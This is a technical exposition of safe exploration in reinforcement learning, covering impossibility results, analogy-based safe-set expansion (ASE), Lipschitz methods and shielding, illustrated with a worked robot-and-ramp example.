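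More accurate estimates do not help either. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities leads an agent to a policy that is certain to violate the safety requirement, although a perfectly safe policy exists. With discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, a small enough error reduces the agent's reward only slightly. But even a tiny error can eliminate safety over an unlimited run, because that safety depends on whether a probability is exactly zero.

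### Formal impossibility results

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved a general version of this argument. They consider requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They call a requirement learnable if an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states and actions, the inverse of the permitted error and the inverse of the permitted failure probability. They show that a requirement is learnable only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets it. This condition holds for "avoid X for 100 steps" but not for "never reach X".

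Their simplest example has a starting state and two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it first leaves the starting state, the agent cannot tell the actions apart and can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

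samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 32 samples for p = 0.05 and 1,609 for p = 0.001, and no finite number is enough for every p. The bound applies even to a learner that may sample any pair at will without suffering the consequences, so it applies to a safe explorer too.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety requirements. They allow the algorithm to output a new policy after every step and require only that the number of poor policies stay below some limit N. This limit may depend in any way on the size of the problem, the accuracy and the confidence, but not on the transition probabilities. Their proof uses two environments with the same two actions. In each environment, one action is harmless and the other leads to damage with probability η, but the harmless action in one is the damaging action in the other. A good policy almost always picks the harmless action, so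 no policy is good in both environments. If η is small enough, the algorithm probably sees no damage in its first 2N + 1 steps and receives the same data in both environments. Each of its 2N + 1 policies is poor in at least one environment, so at least N + 1 of them are poor in the same environment, which exceeds the limit.

The theorem of Roderick and colleagues is consistent with these results because their bound on learning time also depends on 1/τ.

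### Ways round the impossibility

Yang, Littman and Carbin describe several workarounds, including a declared minimum probability. An algorithm can also use a finite horizon, report the accuracy it has achieved so far, or rely on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

Two later papers extend these options. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of any run determines its value to within a small error. Discounted reward has this property, but permanent safety does not, because a run can be safe for a million steps and then end in damage. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) keeps the unlimited horizon and gives an algorithm that needs a number of samples polynomial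 in the usual quantities and in the recurrence time. The recurrence time is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, the same recurring behaviour as an infinite one.

Neither result removes a safe explorer's need to know τ. Replacing permanent safety with a continuous objective means accepting some risk, and the recurrence time depends on the same rare events. In the building where R back fails once in 100 million trials, a run typically must last something like 100 million steps before its long-term outcome becomes clear. Both papers are also about finding a good policy in the end, whereas a safe explorer must avoid damage while it is still learning.

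### If τ is set too high

An agent that assumes too large a τ stops collecting observations too early. Suppose the robot decides whether R rush is safe by counting observations from a harmless ramp that behaves identically. The true probability of X is 0.05. The table below shows what happens when the robot assumes a larger minimum.

| Assumed τ | Samples by counting | Chance that X is still unseen | Samples by L1 rule |
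|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 167 | 0.02% | 32,989 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 1.6% | 8,248 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 14% | 2,062 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 51% | 330 |

If the robot has not yet seen X, it estimates the probability of reaching X at zero and treats that outcome as impossible. It therefore adds R rush to its estimated safe set, and containment fails. The mistake is permanent in the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues, which never removes a pair from the set. This can happen even if all the confidence intervals are correct, since their width does not depend on τ.

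The L1 rule is much less sensitive to a wrong τ. Even with an assumed τ of 0.5, it takes 330 samples, and the chance that they all miss X is about one in 22 million. The samples that seem wasted therefore protect against a wrong τ, but only to a limited extent. With τ set to 0.05, the rule takes 33,000 samples, which would still have a 72% chance of missing a hazard with probability one in 100,000.

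Some valid τ always exists in a finite environment, as Roderick and colleagues point out, but knowing one is difficult. If the agent sees some next state far less often than an assumed τ would allow, the data can show that τ is too high. Confirming τ from data would again mean ruling out arbitrarily rare events, so the value has to come from knowledge of the system. Ashok and colleagues consider knowing τ a light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions with known limits on their rates, or computer models whose description states the probabilities. The assumption is harder to justify for a physical robot, where a worn cable may snap once in a million climbs.

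A designer who is unsure of τ can choose a smaller value, which is valid if the larger one was. Dividing τ by ten multiplies the samples needed by about ten under counting and by a hundred under the L1 rule. The L1 rule needs 33,000 samples for τ = 0.05. With that many samples, counting would support a τ of about 1/3,900.

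## Judging actions that have never been tried

The robot may go up to the ramp only once it knows that C up is safe, but so far it can find the support of a pair only by sampling that pair. To judge a pair it has not sampled, it has to know that the action behaves like one it has already tried.

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent in a deterministic environment must assume some kind of continuity to expand its safe set beyond the largest closed one that its current model allows. Without that assumption, data from inside the set cannot narrow down what could happen outside it. With it, a larger safe set yields more data to improve the model, and a better model lets the agent certify a larger set. Exploration ends when neither can improve the other, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium.

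### Practising somewhere harmless

Roderick and colleagues use the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. A walker would want to practise first on a similar rope a few feet above the ground. They describe the walker's state by which rope he is on and his position along it, and assume that a given step changes his position in the same way on both ropes.

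Their agent receives this kind of knowledge in two parts. The first is a map α between corresponding next states. If (s, a) is an untried pair and (s̃, ã) a tried one, α takes each next state s′ of the untried pair to its counterpart for the tried pair. The second is a number Δ between 0 and 2, which bounds the L1 distance between the two transition distributions after this translation:

Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ, summed over all states s′.

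In the rope example, α maps each position on the real rope to the corresponding position on the practice rope, and Δ is 0. Without α, the two distributions would have no next state in common, because a step on the practice rope never ends on the real one. Their L1 distance would be 2, the maximum, and the comparison would be useless.

Suppose the robot's building also has a low practice ramp P next to the dock. A soft mat M lies beside the ramp, and the robot can always return from the mat to the dock. All the practice pairs belong to the initial safe set.

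| Practice pair | Next states | Real pair | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| D up | P (0.8), D (0.2) | C up | R (0.8), C (0.2) |
| P back | D (0.9), P (0.1) | R back | C (0.9), R (0.1) |
| P rush | D (0.95), M (0.05) | R rush | C (0.95), X (0.05) |

Here α matches R with P, C with D, and X with M, and Δ is 0 in every row. By practising the first two pairs, the robot learns that C up leads only to R or C and that R back leads only to C or R, so it can add both to its estimated safe set. About one practice rush in twenty ends on the mat. Since α matches the mat with X, the robot learns that rushing on the real ramp can cause damage without ever having rushed there.

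### How close the match has to be

Real analogies are rarely exact. The agent estimates T(s, a, s′) for the untried pair by using the observed frequency of α(s′) for the tried pair. Let ε be the width of the tried pair's confidence interval. When that interval holds, the observed frequencies differ from the tried pair's true probabilities by at most ε in total. Those probabilities differ from the untried pair's by at most Δ. If α never gives two next states the same counterpart, the total error is at most ε + Δ by the triangle inequality. The transferred interval holds whenever the original one does, so analogies do not use up any of the permitted failure probability.

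For each pair, the agent takes the smallest of the width from the pair's own data and the widths transferred from all other pairs. If this is below τ/2, the agent accepts the estimated support as exact. With τ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.025. A width of 0.01 and a Δ of 0.01 add up to 0.02, which is below the threshold. With a Δ of 0.02, the sum is 0.03, so the agent must keep practising. The next table shows how much practice each Δ requires in the enlarged seven-state building, with a failure probability of 0.001 per interval.

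| Δ | Width needed for the practice pair | Practice samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 37,581 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 104,392 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 939,523 |
| 0.025 or more | none is small enough | no number is enough |

This rule is stricter than safety alone requires. Every transition has probability zero or at least τ, so if one pair can reach a state and the other cannot reach its counterpart, the two probabilities differ by at least τ. A Δ below τ therefore guarantees that the two supports match. The robot can then list the next states it observes from the practice pair, and after 173 samples the list is complete with probability 99.9%, whether Δ is 0 or 0.04.

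Errors from analogies do not build up as the safe set grows, because the agent transfers only widths that come from a pair's own samples. After certifying C up, it can also sample that pair directly.

### Why exploration needs familiar return paths

A valid bound Δ is enough to keep the estimated safe set inside the true one, even if the bound is too large to be useful. An agent that finds no similar pairs certifies nothing new and stays in its initial safe set, which is safe and communicating. The proof of containment therefore requires no assumption about how many good analogies exist.

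Roderick and colleagues need a further assumption to prove that their agent eventually acts almost as well as the best safe policy. For any safe set that contains Z0, and any pair on its edge that belongs to the true safe set, some safe policy leads from that pair back into the set. They assume that every pair outside the set that this policy might use, including the edge pair itself, has a counterpart inside with Δ at most τ/4. This is half of the τ/2 threshold, which leaves the other half for sampling error. With τ = 0.05, for example, Δ can be at most 0.0125.

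In the robot's building, the assumption covers both C up and R back. If the practice ramp had no counterpart to R back, the robot could learn that C up leads only to the ramp or the corridor, but not whether it could get down again, so it would have to stay off the ramp forever. Roderick and colleagues' algorithm would also mark C up as unsafe, because it discards edge pairs for which it finds nothing useful to practise. This mistake would reduce the robot's reward but would not endanger it.

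Roderick and colleagues concede that the assumption may seem stringent, since it must hold for every safe set the agent might have while learning. They argue that they need it because the best safe policy might use any part of the true safe set, so an agent that has to match that policy must be able to certify any part as safe. Earlier methods, including that of Turchetta and colleagues, do not need the assumption because they do not guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

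### Lipschitz bounds for deterministic movement

When transitions are deterministic, trying a state-action pair once reveals which state it leads to. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, combine this with Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. They assume that taking the same action from two states a distance d apart leads to next states at most L_s·d apart, and that changing the action by d moves the next state by at most L_a·d. The agent knows both constants.

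Suppose the agent has once taken action a′ in state s′ and landed in s″. If it takes an untried action a in state s, it must land within

L_s·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′)

of s″. Every observed transition gives such a region, and the possible outcomes of the untried pair are the states that lie in all of them. New data can only shrink this set.

The agent adds a state to its safe set if some action there can lead only to states already in the set, and it repeats the check until it finds no more such states. It may not know exactly where the action leads, but it already knows a way back from every possible outcome. This rule guarantees that the agent can return to the initial set, which rules out traps like the basement.

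In one of the test environments, a robot jumps along a line with mud on both sides. The ground is dry within 3 units of the centre, where a jump of size a moves the robot by a. Further out, the mud shortens every jump, and the robot cannot move at all once it is 9 or more units from the centre. Jumps can be up to 12 units long. The constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1, and the initial safe set is the dry ground from −3 to 3.

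From position 3, a jump of −3 lands at 0. The same jump from position 4 must land within 3 units of 0, on dry ground, so position 4 is safe. A mirrored jump from −3 shows the same for −4. The safe set then extends to 4 on both sides, so the rule can admit positions up to 4.33, then 4.44, and so on up to just short of 4.5. Two jumps widen the safe set by half. To extend it further, the robot has to jump from the newly certified positions.

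This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, because it involves no sampling error. The agent observes each transition exactly, and the Lipschitz bounds hold for all pairs, so the set of possible outcomes always contains the true one. With random transitions, even a long series of trials can miss a possible next state. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that extending their method to random transitions, or learning the constants during exploration, would make the guarantee weaker than certainty.

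Several ways of choosing the next action were compared in simulation. On the muddy line, an agent that chose at random among all actions got stuck after only a few actions. The best of the safe methods picked the action that was expected to reduce uncertainty the most per step. A method that aimed directly at enlarging the safe set did well at first but then fell behind.

The second environment was a hilly line on which the robot could jump at most 0.3 units and could not return from slopes that were too steep. The method that aimed directly at enlarging the safe set reached −6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other, then stayed near −6.2 for the rest of a 2,000-action run. No method certified the whole safe range, from −6.6 to 6.6, within 600 actions. The experiment provides little evidence about the value of caution, since random exploration never failed either, because the jumps were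 short and the slopes near the centre pushed the robot back.

Both environments have only one dimension. With more dimensions, the boundary that the agent must explore grows exponentially.

Yang and colleagues also use Lipschitz continuity and aim for the least uncertain model the data allow, one from which no possible outcome can be removed without more data. Finding this model is equivalent to the clique problem, the search for a group of mutually connected points in a network. That problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Their algorithm removes only the outcomes that a simpler test can rule out. In experiments on standard control tasks, it expanded the safe set without violating any constraint and converged within a few rounds.

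### One wrong value

All these certificates depend on the similarity measure being correct. Suppose someone fits a rail to the practice ramp, so that P rush now always ends at the dock, but Δ between P rush and R rush stays at 0. The true distance is now |0.95 − 1| + |0.05 − 0| = 0.1. The robot practises 37,581 times, never lands on the mat, and concludes that R rush can lead only to the corridor. It then adds R rush to its estimated safe set, which is no longer contained in the true safe set.

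More practice does not help, because the data about the practice ramp are already correct. The small failure probability in Roderick and colleagues' theorem does not cover this error either, because it accounts only for unlucky samples.

Only a large error in Δ can break containment. If two pairs have different supports, the true distance between them is at least 2τ, just as an estimate that misses a next state is off by at least 2τ. The agent transfers a support only if the stated Δ is below τ/2, so a Δ that breaks containment must be less than a quarter of the true distance. If the supports match, an understated Δ can make the estimated frequencies inaccurate but cannot make the agent certify a dangerous pair. A designer therefore doesn't need to know Δ precisely, but must be right about whether two actions have the same possible outcomes.

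A faulty map α can cause the same problem. If α matched X with a state that the practice rush never reaches, the robot would estimate the probability of damage at zero even with the mat in place.

A designer will usually state one rule that covers many pairs, so a mistake in it can affect all of them. In a platform game that Roderick and colleagues use as a test, Δ is 0 between pairs with the same action on the same type of surface and 1 between pairs on different surfaces. A jump from concrete always reaches full height, while a jump from ice does so only half the time. If the rule treated ice like concrete, an agent could practise on concrete and then certify a jump from an icy edge as safe, even though it would fall short half the time.

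### Where the measure comes from

Roderick and colleagues wrote the measure Δ by hand for each of their experiments. In one of them, a grid, Δ is 0 if the actions are the same and the states are at most five steps apart, and 1 otherwise. They knew these values were right because they had built the environments themselves.

Researchers have developed many ways of learning similarity from data, but mostly for other purposes. A common choice is the bisimulation metric. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the distance between two states under a given policy as the difference in reward plus a discounted distance between their next-state distributions. A hazard that is rare or far in the future adds little to this sum, so two actions can have different possible outcomes even when the distance is small. The metric also leaves out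 actions that the policy does not take.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains representations of both states and state-action pairs. Its guarantee limits how much two states can differ in value, which again does not rule out a rare next state. The lax bisimulation metric, described in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is closer to an analogy function because it compares state-action pairs and allows the two environments to have different actions.

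*Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) learns how many actions separate one state from another, using only recorded sequences of states. That is useful for planning, but a state can be one action away from a safe state and still be unsafe, like the drop beyond a ledge.

Work on safe exploration more often assumes a known Lipschitz constant. Murali and colleagues assume one for the functions that give each state's reward and safety, and note that such assumptions are very common in control. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead estimates local constants and recomputes them at every step. It leaves global constants, which would support stronger guarantees, to future work.

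Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that data can give a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper bound unless they cover every point, because the function might change faster somewhere between or beyond the samples. Keslin estimates the constant as the smallest value statistically compatible with the data, and proves that this estimate approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. The proof requires points drawn from the whole space, but a safe explorer can sample only inside its safe set.

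The same limit applies to Δ. If the robot can sample two pairs, it can refute a stated Δ when their frequencies differ by more than Δ plus the two interval widths. It cannot test the values of Δ it needs most, because they involve pairs it has never tried.

The muddy line shows that estimating L_s from inside the safe set can fail badly. On the dry ground, a jump always moves the robot by its full length, so any two landing points are as far apart as the starting points. All the data from the initial safe set therefore give L_s = 1, although the true constant is 3. With L_s = 1, the two jumps that should certify positions up to 4.5 certify positions up to 6, then 9, then 12, and eventually the whole line. The robot would then judge it safe to jump 12 units from position 3, and would get permanently stuck deep in the mud at position 15.

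Overestimating the constant, by contrast, only slows exploration. With L_s = 6, the same two jumps would certify positions up to 3.6, so the robot would need more jumps to get as far. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or from a high-fidelity simulation, and practitioners have to judge case by case whether the assumption holds. On the muddy line, a designer who knows only that there is mud somewhere ahead has information that the robot cannot get from its data on dry ground.

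## Growing the estimated set without losing safety or a way back

The robot can use analogies to predict where an untried action leads. But the action's safety also depends on what the robot could do afterwards, so the robot cannot judge each state-action pair separately. Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues, considers all the pairs whose transitions it has estimated precisely enough and computes which of them it can add to the estimated safe set together.

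### The three loops

The candidates are the pairs outside the current set that cause no immediate danger and have an interval width below τ/2. If the confidence bounds are admissible, the estimated support of such a pair is exact, so ASE knows every state that a candidate can lead to. It then runs three loops:

1. The reach loop starts from the states of the current set and marks every candidate available there. It then marks the candidates available in any state that a marked candidate can lead to, and continues until it finds no more. It discards the unmarked ones.
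2. The return loop works backwards from the current set. It keeps a candidate that can lead to a state in the set, or to a state where it has already kept another candidate. It discards the rest.
3. The closure loop discards any candidate that can lead to a state with no remaining pair. Each removal may leave another state empty, so the loop repeats this check until it removes nothing.

ASE then returns to the reach loop with the remaining candidates. It repeats the loops until a full round discards none of them, then adds those left to the estimated safe set.

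Suppose the robot knows all the supports in the original five-state building and its current set is Z0, which consists of D stay, D go and C back. The other six pairs outside X are all candidates because none of them causes damage immediately.

| Candidate | Can lead to | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C up | R, C | kept | kept |
| R back | C, R | kept | kept |
| R rush | C, X | discarded by closure loop | – |
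| B climb | C, X | discarded by closure loop | – |
| B stay | B | kept | discarded by return loop |
| C down | B | kept | discarded by return loop |

In round one, the robot can reach every candidate, and every candidate has some chance of leading back. B stay passes the return loop because the robot could climb out of the basement afterwards. The closure loop then discards R rush and B climb, since both can lead to X. It keeps C down because the basement still has B stay and so is not an empty state.

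In round two, B climb is no longer available as a way out, so the return loop discards B stay and C down. The third round changes nothing. Adding C up and R back to Z0 gives five pairs, which make up the true safe set.

One round was not enough because the return loop relied on a climb that the closure loop later removed. Running the closure loop first would make one round enough in this building, but no order works in every building. Suppose that going up also had a small chance of dropping the robot into the basement. The closure loop would remove R rush and B climb, and the return loop would then remove B stay and C down. C up could lead to an empty state only after those removals, so the closure loop would have to run again to remove it. The robot could then no longer get to the ramp, and the reach loop would have to remove R back.

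Every round except the last discards at least one candidate, so the number of rounds is at most the number of candidates plus one. ASE has to repeat the computation only when the width of another pair falls below τ/2, because the list of candidates stays the same until then.

The result is the maximal end component around the current set, restricted to pairs whose transitions are known well enough. A programmer could therefore merge the current set into a single state and run one of the faster end-component algorithms instead. Shinde and colleagues use a similar cycle for robots with known transition probabilities but unknown hazard locations. It checks immediate safety, then safe return, then safe arrival.

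### Pairs that can only join together

A real robot learns the supports gradually, so in the enlarged building with the practice ramp, its estimated safe set depends on which practice pairs it has sampled often enough.

| Sufficiently practised | Candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The set stays as it is |
| D up | C up | The closure loop discards C up, because the robot knows no safe action at R |
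| P back | R back | The reach loop discards R back, because no certified pair or candidate leads to R |
| D up, P back | C up, R back | ASE adds both |
| D up, P back, P rush | C up, R back, R rush | ASE adds C up and R back; the closure loop discards R rush |

C up and R back both belong to the true safe set, but neither can join the estimated set alone. If only C up were added, the robot would get stuck on the ramp. If only R back were added, the set would contain a state that the robot could not reach by certified actions. A rule that adds pairs one at a time, and only if the enlarged set is communicating, would therefore never let the robot go up.

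This is also why the analogy assumption has to cover whole return paths. If the only way back down from the ramp were a sequence of ten different actions, the robot would need enough data on all ten before it could take the first step up.

### Why the enlarged set is communicating and safe

Suppose the confidence bounds are admissible. If the current set contains Z0, is communicating and has no dangerous pairs, then the enlarged set has the same properties. The initial set, Z0, has these properties, so they hold throughout learning.

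The enlarged set contains no dangerous pairs, because ASE never accepts one as a candidate. It is also closed. The pairs already in the set cannot lead out of it, because the set was closed before the new pairs were added. For each surviving candidate, every state in its estimated support still had a pair in the last round of the closure loop, and these estimated supports are exact.

The enlarged set is also communicating. The last round discarded nothing, so every path that the loops found in that round uses only pairs in the enlarged set. The reach loop found a path from the current set to every survivor, and the return loop found a path from every survivor back to the current set. The current set is itself communicating, so the robot can travel between any two of its states. It can therefore get from any state in the enlarged set to any other with positive probability, going through the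 current set if necessary. Because the enlarged set is closed and finite, the robot can do so with probability 1.

This implies that the enlarged set is inside the true safe set. After taking any pair in the enlarged set, the robot is in a state of the set, and from there it can reach Z0 with probability 1 using only safe pairs. Every pair is therefore returnable under the real transition probabilities, as the definition of the true safe set requires. ASE cannot compare its estimate with the true safe set, but it only needs to ensure that the estimate contains Z0, has no dangerous pairs and is communicating.

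### Initial pairs with wide intervals

This proof has to treat the pairs in Z0 separately. Before its first step, the robot has no samples, so the interval for D go is much wider than τ/2 and the estimated support of D go is unreliable. If ASE applied the width test to every pair in the set, no pair would pass and the robot could never collect its first sample.

The proof does not need these supports because the designer has guaranteed that Z0 is closed and communicating. The reach loop only needs the list of states in Z0, and the return loop can stop as soon as it finds a way to one of them. Containment therefore holds even if the interval for D go never narrows. For the same reason, an implementation should not run the closure loop on pairs in Z0. A wrong estimate could make the loop discard an action that the robot needs to get home.

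Pairs that ASE adds later must pass the width test, but only once. Under Roderick and colleagues' formula, a pair's width shrinks as its sample grows, and the agent always uses the narrowest interval available, so a width below τ/2 stays below it.

### Completeness

An algorithm that never added anything to Z0 would also keep its estimate safe and communicating. Roderick and colleagues therefore also prove completeness (Lemma 6), meaning that ASE adds the pairs it already has enough data to certify. Let W be a communicating set of safe pairs that contains the current set, and suppose that every pair in W outside the current set has a width below τ/2. Then the enlarged set contains all of W.

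ASE keeps every pair in W because none of them can be the first it discards. While all of W remains, the reach loop finds a path to each of its pairs and the return loop finds a path back, because W is communicating and contains the current set. The closure loop removes none of them because W is closed. The enlarged set is itself a set of this kind, so it is the largest one, and the order of the loops cannot affect the result.

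The estimated safe set equals the true safe set if the true safe set is communicating and every pair in it has a narrow enough interval.

Completeness is relative to the width test. A robot could instead choose its candidates by counting next states, which takes far fewer samples, and run the same three loops much earlier. The proofs of connectivity and containment would still hold, since they only require the supports to be correct.

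### Choosing what to practise

The width test requires so many samples of each pair that a robot could take far too long to do anything useful if it practised everything in a large building. ASE therefore practises only what could help it earn more reward. It plans with model-based interval estimation (MBIE), a method that Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008. MBIE finds the best policy for the transition function that allows the most reward among those within its confidence intervals.

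Roderick and colleagues call this policy optimistic. It may contain uncertified actions, so the agent first explores inside the safe set to find out whether the pairs along the planned path are safe. If some are unsafe, it computes a new plan without them. The agent carries out the plan only once all the pairs on its path belong to the estimated safe set.

Suppose R rush earns the robot the most reward, R back earns a little, and everything else earns nothing. The robot has no data about C down, so it may plan as if this action leads straight to the ramp. But it has no counterpart for C down that it could practise, so ASE rules out the action, which is in fact unsafe.

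The next plan is to go up and rush. After enough practice rushes, some of which end on the mat, the robot has learned that R rush can lead to X and drops it from the plan. The best remaining plan is to go up and come back. Once the robot has practised D up and P back enough, ASE certifies C up and R back together, and the robot can leave for the ramp.

ASE is optimistic when it decides what to learn and cautious when it decides what to do. It needs both, because an robot guided only by optimism would have rushed on the real ramp, while one guided only by caution would stay safe but have no reason to practise on the ramp rather than anywhere else. The robot does not practise in a distant wing of the building if it could not earn more there even under the most favourable assumptions. But optimism also makes completely unknown actions look attractive, so a robot that starts with little data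 may investigate many actions that turn out to be useless.

The search for a plan must end because the robot rules out at least one pair each time a plan fails, and there are finitely many pairs. The assumption that every return path has close counterparts inside the safe set keeps ASE from ruling out pairs that the best safe policy needs. Without those pairs, the search could end with a poor result.

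### The guarantee

The theorem of Roderick and colleagues covers both safety and performance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an unsafe pair, and the number of steps on which it does more than ε worse than the best safe policy is at most of the order of

H · m · |S||A| · ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)).

This kind of guarantee is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". H is the communication time, which depends on how long the agent needs to travel between states, and m is the number of samples it may need of each pair. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it.

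The factors in the formula correspond to parts of the learning process. The agent needs at most m useful samples of each of the |S||A| pairs, and each attempt to get one takes about H steps. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so a plan can fall short of its predicted value by ε only if the agent has a chance of at least about ε(1 − γ) of meeting a pair it does not know well. On average, at least one in about every 1/(ε(1 − γ)) such attempts therefore yields a useful sample. The factor ln(1/δ) allows for the possibility that fewer attempts succeed than average.

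The optimistic plan leads to a nearly optimal result. Its predicted return is at least that of the best safe policy, provided that ASE has not ruled out any state-action pair that this policy uses. When the agent follows the plan, it either obtains nearly the predicted return or visits pairs it still has to learn about, and it can visit such pairs only a limited number of times.

The bound is very large even for a small building. The enlarged building has 13 pairs outside X, including the robot's return from the mat. For τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, about 71,000 samples per pair bring every interval's width below τ/2 while all the intervals hold at once. If H is 10, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.95, the formula gives about 5.5 billion steps, not counting a constant factor or any further samples needed for near-optimality. Halving τ would more than quadruple this number.

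Safety does not depend on this number, so an agent that stops early still has a communicating set inside the true safe set. The bound is for the worst case, where the agent has to sample every pair separately and needs many attempts for each useful sample.

### Experiments on a grid and a platform game

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid world and in the platform game with concrete and icy surfaces. They ran five trials and compared ASE with other safe methods, including a safe version of R-Max, and with methods without safety restrictions, including MBIE. R-Max assumes that every state-action pair gives the highest possible reward until the agent has tried that pair a set number of times.

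ASE never entered an unsafe state. MBIE plans the same way but has no safe set to keep it out of unsafe states, and Roderick and colleagues label it unsafe.

ASE also took far fewer suboptimal actions than the other safe methods. Those methods also restrict the agent to safe actions, so this result supports ASE's targeted choice of what to explore.

The record of zero unsafe states is limited evidence of safety because there were so few trials. A method with a 45% chance of an accident in each trial would still complete five trials without one about 5% of the time. With a 26% chance, it would complete all ten trials, five in each environment, without an accident about as often. The experiments also used analogies that Roderick and colleagues knew to be correct, so they do not test what happens when one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. The case for ASE's safety therefore rests mainly on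 the proof.

### Later work on unknown, random transitions

ASE has to learn the supports, but much of the later work assumes that the agent knows them. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) consider an agent that knows which states can follow each action, but not the transition probabilities or which transitions are unsafe. It learns which transitions are unsafe from noisy measurements of a safety value that must stay below a known limit at every step.

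Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret without knowing the transition supports, which are the sets of next states that each action can lead to from each state. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best safe policy, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step shrinks to zero. An agent that wrongly believes an action can lead to an unsafe state will never try it, even if it is the best action available, while one that overlooks an unsafe next state will eventually end up there.

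The argument is convincing for an agent that can learn about an action only by taking it. In ASE, the agent can infer an action's support before taking it, by practicing on analogous state-action pairs and using a known τ. The prior knowledge the agent needs can therefore be either known supports or analogies.

The algorithm of Shi and colleagues works in episodes of fixed length that always start in the same state. It estimates the safe states for each step, working backwards from the end of the episode, and allows only actions whose every possible next state is in the estimate for the following step. This does the same job as ASE's closure loop. The algorithm has no counterpart to ASE's return loop because its agent goes back to the start after every episode. Connectivity matters in ASE because the agent is never restarted. In the robot's building, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues would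 count going down to the basement and staying there until the episode ends as safe.

Shi and colleagues also need a counterpart to Z0, namely a set of transitions that the agent knows to be safe before the first episode. They use a linear model in which data about one transition also help to predict others, as analogies do. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. It also grows as a safety-related parameter shrinks, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

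*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) doesn't assume that the agent knows some safe actions in advance. As a result, the agent violates the constraints while it learns. The guaranteed limit on the total violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so running a hundred times as many episodes raises it about tenfold. The limit on the average violation per episode therefore falls. That may be acceptable if a violation means a slightly overheated motor, but not if a single visit to X would destroy the robot.

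Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask a mentor for help, and it transfers what it learns to similar states. Its regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it asks less and less often. Their guarantee also covers infinitely many states, whereas ASE needs a finite number. If the building had no practice ramp, ASE would permanently rule out C up, but an agent with a mentor could ask whether to go up. The mentor has to know the answer, so this approach is unsuitable for places that nobody understands yet.

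Several papers from 2026 use shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows all the supports but not the probabilities. Under the strict standard of safety, the supports would be enough for ASE's three loops to find the true safe set before the first step, as they did in the five-state example. Galesloot and colleagues also need the probabilities because a probabilistic shield permits some risk. They estimate the probabilities during exploration and update the shield as the estimates improve, which raises the question of how to balance exploration against safety in the meantime.

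*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a range for each unknown probability and builds a shield that works for every value in these ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the agent meets its safety requirement with at least the chosen probability, both during and after learning. One version of *RECREG* (2026) estimates unknown transitions from the number of visits to each state-action pair. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, but it checks the risk only over a limited number of steps, while ASE's guarantee covers runs of any length.

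*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021) comes closest to ASE's return requirement. Its agent enters states it does not know well, but has a limited budget for the costs it may incur there. It also has a policy for getting back to familiar states, planned for the worst transition probabilities consistent with its data. A robot with such a budget could try the real ramp without a practice ramp, as long as the worst-case cost there was within the budget.

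## When movement is known but the hazards are not

ASE is given the actions that cause immediate damage and has to learn where each action leads. Many robots have the opposite problem. A planetary rover that drives one metre north almost always ends up there, but the ground may turn out to be too steep. Turchetta and colleagues designed their algorithm, SafeMDP, for this case. Every action leads to a single known next state, but each state s has an unknown safety value r(s). A state is safe if r(s) is at least a known threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of r in the states it visits.

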